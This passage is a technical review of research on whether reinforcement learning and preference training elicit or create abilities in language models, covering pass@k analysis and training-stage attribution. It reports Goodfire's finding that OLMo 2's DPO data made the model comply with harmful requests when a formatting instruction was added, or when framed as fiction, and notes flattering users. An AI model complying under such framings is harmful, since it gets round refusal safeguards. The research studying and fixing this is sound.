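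With 256 samples, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%. With borrowed tokens, the figure was 67.5%, significantly higher than the trained model's, although the lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices therefore seem to help with some problems that it doesn't solve when writing alone. A likely reason is that its own responses vary less than the base model's. In 16 responses to a problem, it used an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

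### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang's own study compares 20 released models with the checkpoints where their reinforcement learning started. Those starting checkpoints already wrote long reasoning, so they are not base models in the sense used here. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is whether the model answers before it reaches the token limit. Reliability is how often its finished answers are right. Reach is the released model's score on problems where the starting checkpoint finished eight attempts and failed them all, minus the starting checkpoint's score on problems where the released model finished eight attempts and failed them all.

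Leaving reach aside,

pass@1 = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are right

If a checkpoint finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, it scores 42%. If training only makes its answers shorter, so that it finishes 90%, it scores 63% even though it still gets 70% of its finished answers right.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang also picked problems on which the trained models did better than the earlier checkpoints at 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 64,000, the earlier checkpoints' score on these problems rose from 44% to 80%, above the 68% that the trained models scored at 4,000. Researchers who give both checkpoints too few tokens could easily mistake shorter answers for better reasoning.

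Sixteen of the 20 models started from checkpoints that almost always finished within the limit used in training. On physics problems, reliability added an average of 3.2 points to their scores and finishing added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just five held up. For 121 of them, the checks went as follows:

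| What happened on checking | Problems |
|---|---|
| The earlier checkpoint solved it within 56 more samples | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when both models answered again | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model's physics was really better | 3 |

The reverse happened at least as often. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the trained models solved 128 problems on which the earlier checkpoint had completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, while the earlier checkpoints solved 153 that the trained models had failed in the same way. Someone who counted only the first group would mistake what was mostly sampling noise for new abilities.

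In another check, language models read pairs of solutions and identified the step that made the trained model right and the earlier checkpoint wrong. All 26 such steps also appeared in other samples from the earlier checkpoint. In 17 cases, the earlier checkpoint had written the step in a wrong solution but failed to carry it through.

Yang's definition of reach is strict, however, because it leaves out problems that the earlier checkpoint never solved but on which some attempts hit the token limit. Counting those would raise the reach of ProRL v2, a model from the long-training project, to 6.7 points. The main physics set also contains only problems that another checkpoint sometimes solved, which limits how much reach could appear. On a harder set of 671 problems without this filter, reach was still at most 1.8 points.

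### Evidence for new ability

The original *ProRL* recipe combined many training steps with varied tasks and periodically reset the reference model, a copy that training keeps the model close to. Du, Tang and colleagues tested longer training on a small scale. Their short run had leveled off because its learning rate was falling. When they continued from that point for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, accuracy regardless of format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model.

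Removing a set of features involved in arithmetic from a trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. Activating the same features in the untrained model added only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. Training therefore did more than switch on a fixed set of features. Even so, higher accuracy on single answers doesn't rule out that the untrained model could have found the same solutions with more samples.

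*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 features whose scores for reasoning were near zero at the first few reinforcement learning checkpoints and clearly positive by the end. The study concludes that training built these behaviors from scratch. The near-zero scores do not establish this, since a feature may be present without yet being associated with reasoning. New probes on the base model would help determine whether the features were absent or just not yet associated with reasoning.

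A problem that a model never solves gives ordinary reinforcement learning almost nothing to work with. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and scores answer i relative to the group:

advantage = (reward of answer i − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer is wrong, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect through the reward. In a small training run of Yang's, a problem's success rate rose only after the model had sampled a success on it.

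In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per training problem to measure how hard it was for the model. They then took ten problems the model had barely solved and ten it had not solved at all, had a stronger model write solutions, and briefly fine-tuned on those solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, average pass@256 on two years of AIME and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under plain reinforcement learning.

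The paper counts 538 cases in which a starting model failed all 256 attempts, and the models solved 226 of these after the new training. The paper's totals imply that the trained models failed only 38 problems that the starting models had solved, so sampling noise can't explain most of the gain. But the counts don't fully match the paper's pass@256 scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems, while the paper counts 86.

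Because a stronger model supplied solutions, the result can't show that reinforcement learning created the ability by itself. The main comparison lacks a model trained on those solutions without reinforcement learning afterward. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B solved 23% of AIME 2024 and 12% of AIME 2025 within 256 samples. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B-Base solved 68% of their 120 AIME problems within the same number of samples. The problems and possibly the checkpoints differ, but such a large gap suggests that the prompt or the token limit lowered the first model's scores. If so, some of the apparent new ability might be better formatting or finishing more answers within the limit.

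The average for plain reinforcement learning also combines very different results. Pass@256 rose by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by about 15 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the average is a poor guide to the training's effect on a given model.

Training might also let a model solve new problems by combining skills it already has. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can learn through reinforcement learning to compose known skills into new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how solutions can come within reach even when training only improves existing steps. As with the ten-token answers discussed earlier, independent errors make success fall exponentially with the number of steps:

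| Steps needed | One attempt, each step 70% reliable | 256 attempts, each step 70% reliable | One attempt, each step 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 18% | 36% |
| 40 | 0.00006% | 0.02% | 13% |

If training raises the reliability of each step from 70% to 95%, a 40-step problem goes from practically impossible to solvable in a few tries, even though the model has learned no new kind of step. Yang's reliability and reach can therefore have the same cause. More reliable steps mostly make success more frequent on short problems, but they can make long problems solvable in practice.

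### Selecting and improving strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning. They invented an arithmetic with 11 numbers, each written as an arbitrary symbol. In evaluation problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number. In inversion problems, it had to find the starting number that produced a given result.

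Either kind can be solved forward, in the order of the operations, or backward, by undoing them. Working forward is easier for evaluation and working backward for inversion. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions of two to five steps, using one strategy or a random mixture of both. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of either the same length or six to nine steps. The table gives pass@1 on the longer problems:

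| Strategies in the fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies had been choosing between them at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it learned to work forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems, which accounted for most of its improvement. Its ability to carry out each strategy improved more slowly.

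The backward-only model shows the second process by itself. Its accuracy on inversion rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, but its accuracy on evaluation stayed at about 12%, close to the 9% expected from guessing among 11 symbols. With reinforcement learning, the model got better at applying the strategy it already knew to longer problems, but it did not learn the other strategy. That improvement occurred only when the reinforcement learning problems were harder than those in fine-tuning.

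Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition, using problems where the answer to one part is an input to the next. When the fine-tuning data included two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems of three to five parts. Without such examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately.

Before reinforcement learning, the mixed model could use both strategies but didn't reliably choose the right one for each type of problem. The backward-only model could already carry out its strategy, but less reliably as problems got longer. It appears to have lacked the forward strategy, at least for these symbols, and didn't learn it through reinforcement learning.

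### Pass@k as evidence of latent ability

Lucky guesses are a problem for repeated sampling on multiple-choice questions, and they matter on AIME too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

Luck probably helps the earlier checkpoint more because its answers vary more. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' main test, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. If a base model catches up at large k, some of its late successes may therefore come from guessing. Marking samples against another problem's answer, the control described earlier, gives a rough estimate of how many. Reading the reasoning in the correct samples is better, since a right answer after a wrong derivation shouldn't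 count. Cai and colleagues cite studies that found more favorable results for reinforcement learning when the reasoning was judged as well as the final answer.

The choice of problems can also decide the result. If the earlier checkpoint solves nearly everything in 64 samples, as with the 29 fixed problems, training can add little at that k. If the problems are far beyond both checkpoints, the comparison will also show no new ability. The informative problems are those the earlier checkpoint hardly ever solves but that aren't much harder than ones it can solve.

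Benchmark contamination is another problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists it among the weaknesses of reasoning tests. If pretraining included a problem and its solution, the base model may be recalling the solution when it occasionally answers correctly. Training that makes this answer frequent would then be eliciting a memory, even though it would look like it was eliciting reasoning.

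Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed duplicates of AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from their reinforcement learning data, but this doesn't rule out that the base model saw those problems in pretraining. The base model scored 8.9% on those two contests and 11.2% on the two later ones. Memorization should usually favor older problems, so these scores are some evidence against a large memorization effect, although the contests may differ in difficulty. Using problems published after the base model's release is safer. Yang's set of 276 recent contest problems includes some published after every model in the study was released.

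Even when the problems are new and the reasoning is correct, it is unclear how rare a success can be and still count as an ability. Ordinary sampling gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts every model can solve every problem. Pass@k therefore needs a limit on k, and any limit is partly arbitrary. An answer with a probability of 1 in 4,096 is only partly present in the model. Picking it out takes 12 bits of information, and excess description length also measures learning in bits.

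One practical criterion for whether an ability is available is whether reinforcement learning could find the answer. Suppose training samples eight answers to a problem on each of 100 visits. If the success rate stays at 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success across all 800 answers is 55%. At 1 in a million, it is 0.08%. Availability in this sense depends on how long one trains and how many answers one samples. It also matters whether a program can check the answers, because a user who can't tell which of 1,000 answers is right gains little from a high pass@1,000.

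For these reasons, a measured success rate is more informative than a verdict that the checkpoint can or can't solve a problem. Zhang, Lu and colleagues make the related point that pass@k with any finite number of samples can't identify every solution a model could generate.

### Which findings conflict

Most of the results are consistent with each other once difficulty and training length are considered. After short training on problems that the earlier checkpoint sometimes solves, most of the gain is in formatting, finishing and reliability. This was the case for Du, Tang and colleagues' 29 problems, Verma's run and most of the models in Yang's study. Harder problems and longer training leave more room for individual steps to improve until a long solution works. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning applied directly to a trillion-parameter base model, and reports that training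 on hard problems extended what the model could solve. It adds that such training can only build on knowledge from pretraining, which is compatible with the elicitation results.

The gains that Cai and colleagues report don't contradict Yue and colleagues' findings either, because a stronger model supplied some of the solutions. Power sampling partly succeeded on MATH-500 but failed on AIME, probably because the AIME problems are harder.

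The findings on long training only partly conflict. When Yang tested ProRL v2 on physics at its own training limit of 8,000 tokens, the whole gain came from finishing more answers within the limit. Across the released models, the number of training steps also barely correlated with the number of problems they newly and repeatedly solved (0.13). This is evidence against the idea that more steps are enough. But ProRL's training covered a wider range of tasks than physics and mathematics, and Yang's main comparison used only eight samples per problem. Testing both checkpoints with many more samples on the tasks where Liu and colleagues found new solutions would address the disagreement directly.

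The findings on composition conflict more clearly. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they had separately, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that it couldn't without examples of composition. A possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' models occasionally combined the skills before training, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model never did. One could test this by sampling many answers to the composed problems from both starting checkpoints and reading the correct ones.

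## Deciding whether a training stage installed a behavior

Reading those samples might show that a starting checkpoint already combined its skills now and then. Some people would still say that reinforcement learning installed the ability, since the model hardly ever used it before. "Installed" can mean at least five things, and each requires different evidence:

| What the stage did | Tests before the stage | Tests after the stage |
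|---|---|---|
| Taught the concept | Probes, prompts and interventions all fail, and fine-tuning needs a lot of information | The same tests succeed |
| Made the concept readable | Probes fail on ordinary inputs, but a cue or fine-tuning on other items brings the information out | Probes succeed on ordinary inputs |
| Connected the concept to the output | Probes succeed, but changing the representation doesn't change the behavior | Changing the representation changes the behavior |
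| Made the behavior more frequent | The behavior appears in a few of many samples | It appears in many samples, and the representation is much the same |
| Removed something that suppressed it | Weakening some component releases the behavior | That component has less effect, and restoring it suppresses the behavior again |

A training stage can do several of these at once, and a result can fit more than one row. For example, a behavior missing from 100 samples may be rare or suppressed.

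It also matters where the stage begins. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025) argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviors already in the base model. But it counts midtraining as part of post-training, while the terminology used here places midtraining in pretraining. A claim about what a stage did should therefore name the checkpoints before and after it.

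### A habit can be newer than its concept

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally rewarded such metaphors. Any model pretrained on internet text has surely learned what a goblin is, and a probe could probably confirm it. That result wouldn't count against OpenAI's explanation, because knowing what a goblin is doesn't explain why a model would bring up goblins when helping with code.

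In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained Llama 3.1 8B to mention goblins. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts to mention goblins. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they made new pairs in which only the preferred response mentioned them. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research by the interpretability company Goodfire, the trained model brought up goblins in about half its responses, even in unrelated contexts. The data caused this habit, although the model had learned the concept of goblins much earlier.

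Bhalla and colleagues also changed the supervised fine-tuning data because, by default, the model didn't show some of the traits they studied. They note that if a trait is too unlikely after supervised fine-tuning, it is hard to teach in later training without damaging other abilities. This is because preference training mostly changes how likely the model's existing responses are. A later stage can therefore cause a habit when training starts from one checkpoint but fail to produce it from another.

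### Showing that something was absent

Showing that a stage taught a concept requires showing that the earlier checkpoint lacked it. Probes, prompts, interventions and fine-tuning should all fail to find the concept at that checkpoint, since any one of them can miss something that is there. Even fine-tuning, for example, failed to bring out the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li's models had memorized. The same tests should succeed at a later checkpoint, as a positive control.

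An untrained network shows how much the tests can achieve without any prior knowledge. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. The program has access to the model's weights and may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a trained adapter, all of which count toward its length in bits. The best scores they reached with OLMo 3 7B were:

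| Starting weights | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Pretrained | 67.6% | 68.5% |

A score of 25% on GSM8K after fine-tuning would be strong evidence that a checkpoint had learned something relevant in pretraining, but the same score on IFEval would be no evidence of this.

Teaching the behavior should also take a lot of information, as Donoway and colleagues found for abilities a model lacked. But a high estimate of the information needed is weaker evidence than a low one. Finding a short program that produces the behavior proves that little information is enough, but if the shortest known program is long, a shorter one may still exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as upper bounds.

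A base model can't have learned a fact that was settled only after pretraining. If a company tosses a coin after pretraining to decide whether each of 600 products needs a warning, the base model can't contain the list, and learning all of it takes 600 bits on average, whatever the method. Anthropic used timing in a similar way in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blog post on agentic misalignment, so they couldn't have learned about that evaluation from the post. They may still have been trained on many stories about misbehaving AI systems, so the dates rule out only knowledge of the particular test.

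Most behaviors have no such date. Interconnects says it is often safer to assume that a model has already seen a skill in pretraining. That is a reasonable default for a developer deciding how to train a model, but it isn't evidence that the model saw any particular skill.

### Alternative training runs

Even if a behavior is clearly absent before a stage and present after it, comparing the two checkpoints doesn't show what caused it. The content of the data may be responsible, but so may its format, the extra training or chance. Separating these explanations takes additional training runs:

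| Alternative run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Leave the stage out and run the later ones | The behavior would have appeared anyway |
| Keep the stage but replace the relevant data | Something else in the stage caused it |
| Train equally long on unrelated data | Any further training would have caused it |
| Repeat the runs with several random seeds | The difference is due to chance |

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect with the first kind of run. It is the final model's performance minus the performance of a model whose training skipped that stage:

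effect of stage S = performance(full run) − performance(run without S)

This definition can assign two stages an effect of zero when they teach the same thing. If either stage alone is enough to make a model refuse harmful requests, leaving out just one changes nothing. Leaving out both would show their combined effect.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Zhang, Du and colleagues also estimate a stage's effect from records of the original run. Their error bound grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows the stage, which makes early stages the hardest to assess. In a three-stage test on photographs of faces, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.55 for the first stage, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third. With chest X-rays, however, the last stage had the lowest correlation (0.74), so timing isn't the only source of error. Whether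 the method works for large models is still unknown.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, using three seeds for each combination. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. However, the grouping by base model was still weak, with a clustering score of 0.104 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.028 for grouping by data and 0.014 for random grouping.

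Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Pretraining explains the differences between the models better than it explains why the biases appeared. On one measure of belief bias, which also ranges from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero. After each was fine-tuned on its original data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the fine-tuning data were swapped, most of the models kept the sign associated with their base model. Fine-tuning thus seems to have brought out the bias, while the base model largely determined its direction. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the direction may not come from the pretraining data.

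Seeds matter because some biases in the repeated runs were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Even averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5), though the repeated runs used a less resource-intensive training method, which may account for part of the difference.

Different activations in an actual training run and an alternative one don't show that one run learned information the other lacks. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks from identical starting weights. The networks in each pair learned two tasks in opposite orders and then received the same final training. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their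 representations still differed by an average of 0.139 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match, and in a longer experiment, 50,000 updates of shared training did not remove the difference. Yet new probes trained on 500 labeled examples per digit did about equally well on both networks.

### Compliance after OLMo 2's preference training

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a real behavior from when it first appeared to the data responsible, then tests the explanation by retraining. The supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, the model still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95 of 100 samples when the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The earlier checkpoint complied in none of the samples with that instruction.

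Goodfire found the same pattern across 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real chatbot conversations. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

To find the cause, the researchers generated 8,000 other prompts and kept 150 on which only the DPO checkpoint complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present. They ran both checkpoints' responses to each prompt through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the compliant response. They averaged these differences to get a single direction for the behavior. For each of the 378,000 DPO pairs, they then subtracted the average activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred response, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction.

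The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. This pattern probably came from how AI2 built the dataset. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the answer with the highest grade became the preferred response. An answer that followed all the instructions could apparently get a higher grade than a refusal.

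Goodfire then repeated DPO from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint with different versions of the data:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four models | 84% |

The baseline was a new run on the unchanged data, and another control removed the same number of pairs at random. The test requests came from a different source than the 150 prompts used for the ranking. The experiment is good evidence that the preference data caused much of the behavior. Comparing the two checkpoints could not have established this.

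The three percentages don't measure the same thing. Removing pairs only takes away their influence, whereas swapping them also trains the model to refuse, so 63% is the better estimate of what those pairs contributed. The last change removes much more data. If the 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include a response from at least one of the four. Goodfire also tried several ways of choosing the four models, so the best result may be partly luck. Removing the pairs of four randomly chosen models would be a fair control, and training each version with several seeds would show how much the results vary. The changes also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of the reduction may reflect a general increase in refusals.

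The earlier checkpoint already had some of what the behavior requires. Adding the direction to its activations made it comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly affected its answers to the same requests without one. The direction may have supplied some of the behavior, since it comes partly from compliant text written by the later checkpoint. But its effect depended on the formatting instruction, which suggests that the earlier checkpoint already treated the two kinds of request differently.

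The model's ability to write such messages almost certainly came from pretraining, so DPO probably weakened refusal in one kind of context, which is the last of the five meanings. The behavior might also have been present before DPO but very rare. Sampling the earlier checkpoint many thousands of times would test that, and patching its refusal components into the later checkpoint would test whether DPO weakened refusal.

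Goodfire later found a similar problem in Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. Training on it made models more likely to go along with harmful requests presented as fiction, and changing the data or the training fixed this. The same methods only partly removed two other habits, inventing web links and flattering users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. When editing the data doesn't remove a behavior, the stage may still be the cause, because the influence may be spread over many examples that the ranking misses. A training run without the stage would test whether the stage is the cause.

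### Which behaviors are reachable

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a more general criterion based on a model's accessible support, meaning the behaviors it can practically produce within limits on sampling, optimization and divergence from the starting model. Under this criterion, training elicits capability when it changes the likelihood of behaviors already in that set, and creates capability when it adds new ones. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do both, so the training method alone doesn't determine which occurred.

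Before a training stage, a model may already produce the behavior reliably, or it may produce it in only a few of many samples. In these two cases, the training counts as elicitation. It does not if the behavior requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes, or if the behavior is out of reach without new information or tools.

Their argument starts from a standard result about training with a reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the odds between two answers a and b change as follows:

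new odds = old odds × e^((R_a − R_b)/β)

R is an answer's reward and β is the penalty's strength. A rare answer can become common without the model learning anything new if its reward advantage is large enough. No reward can raise a starting probability of zero, and Li and Liu take this as the boundary between elicitation and creation. Since that probability is hardly ever exactly zero, the practical limits have to determine the boundary.

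These limits can give opposite answers. Suppose training raises an answer's probability to 50%:

| Starting probability | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Smallest possible divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 4 bits |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 9 bits |
| 1 in a trillion | About 3 trillion | 19 bits |

The second answer is out of reach under a limit of 10,000 samples but within reach under a limit of 10 bits of divergence. Someone who has a written example of the answer can train the model on it without first finding it by sampling.

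In the OLMo 2 example, the earlier checkpoint complied in none of 100 samples, so by that limit DPO counts as creating the behavior. If we also allow adding a direction to the activations, DPO counts as eliciting it. The criterion also works poorly for stored facts that ordinary fine-tuning can't bring out, such as those in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. A later stage that made these facts accessible would count as creating the behavior, even though it taught none of the facts.

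Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure is easier to apply because it states both a limit on program length and a target score. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, brought the pretrained OLMo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. The program they report for 78.4% was about 275 times as long. With a limit of one kilobyte, 72.2% is reachable, but no one has found a program within that limit that reaches 78.4%. They report the whole curve of score against program length instead of picking a cutoff.

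By their measure, post-training also greatly shortened the program needed for strong performance on GSM8K. The pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, whereas the post-trained model gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Some of that difference may come from practice on the same kind of problem, because the post-training data included training examples for GSM8K.

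Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator and depends on the budget. Their criterion is useful because it requires people to specify what they mean by "reachable", but it doesn't settle a dispute until they agree on the limits. It also can't distinguish teaching a concept from making it readable or connecting it to the output, since all three can make a behavior reachable.

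### Two behaviors with different verdicts

The following numbers are invented. The first five rows show results for one model's checkpoints after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, in that order. The two behaviors are pointing out a false premise in a question and adding a warning to answers about certain products, which the company chose by coin toss. A model that never adds the warning therefore handles about half the products correctly.

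| Invented result | Points out false premises | Warns about the right products |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 1% → 4% → 82% | 50% → 97% → 97% |
| Best prompt that doesn't give the answer away | 45% → 60% → 90% | 50% → 97% → 97% |
| Probe accuracy on new items (guessing gives 50%) | 93% → 94% → 94% | 50% → 91% → 92% |
| Steering changes the behavior more than random directions do | Yes → yes → yes | No → yes → yes |
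| Bits of fine-tuning needed to match the final model | 40 → 25 → 0 | 610 → 0 → 0 |
| Bits needed from the start of pretraining | 900 | 640 |
| Full run, range over three seeds | 79–85% | 96–98% |
| Final result with relevant fine-tuning data replaced | 80% | 50% |
| Final result with relevant DPO data replaced | 9% | 96% |

Both behaviors are missing from the base model's plain answers and common in the final model's. But the base model can already recognize false premises, often points them out when given a suitable prompt, and needs only 40 bits to match the final model. When unrelated pairs replace the relevant DPO data, the rate falls to 9%, far below the range across seeds. We conclude that DPO made an existing behavior frequent.

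The base model fails every test for the product list, and the model passes them all after supervised fine-tuning. The base model also needs almost as many bits as a checkpoint from the start of pretraining, so the rest of pretraining helped very little. Replacing the relevant fine-tuning data brings the final model back to chance. These results show that supervised fine-tuning taught the model the list.

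### What follows from each verdict

A developer who wants to reduce remarks about false premises should change the DPO pairs. Removing the concept from pretraining would be far more expensive and would probably harm other abilities. To keep the model from learning the product list, the developer only needs to leave the list out of the fine-tuning data. If a stage has weakened a safeguard, as DPO apparently did in OLMo 2, the developer can correct that stage's data and rerun the stage from the previous checkpoint.

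The first behavior could easily return even after the developer fixes the DPO data, because 40 bits are enough to bring it back and a later stage might supply them by accident, as OpenAI's personality training did with goblins. The product list can't return in a model that never learned it unless someone supplies it again. But a model that learned the list and was then trained to stop giving the warnings may still have the list in its weights. Fine-tuning that model on half the products and testing it on the other half would help show whether it does.

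An audit of an earlier checkpoint can report how often a behavior appeared under the prompts tried and the fewest bits the auditors needed to elicit it. If that number is small, the developer knows that later training could easily make the behavior common. If it is large, there may still be a way to elicit the behavior with fewer bits that the auditors didn't find.

Such an audit also can't establish how the next checkpoint will behave. Someone who tested OLMo 2 before DPO would have seen it refuse with and without formatting instructions. They couldn't have used the direction that made it comply, because Goodfire computed that direction from the later checkpoint's answers. An audit that covers the next stage therefore has to examine that stage's data too. Bhalla and colleagues do this by running the preference pairs through the earlier checkpoint and finding which internal features separate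 preferred from rejected responses. Goodfire reports that predictions made this way explained about 90% of the variation in what models later learned (R² = 0.9). These predictions apply only to the data examined, so they have to be redone if the data changes.
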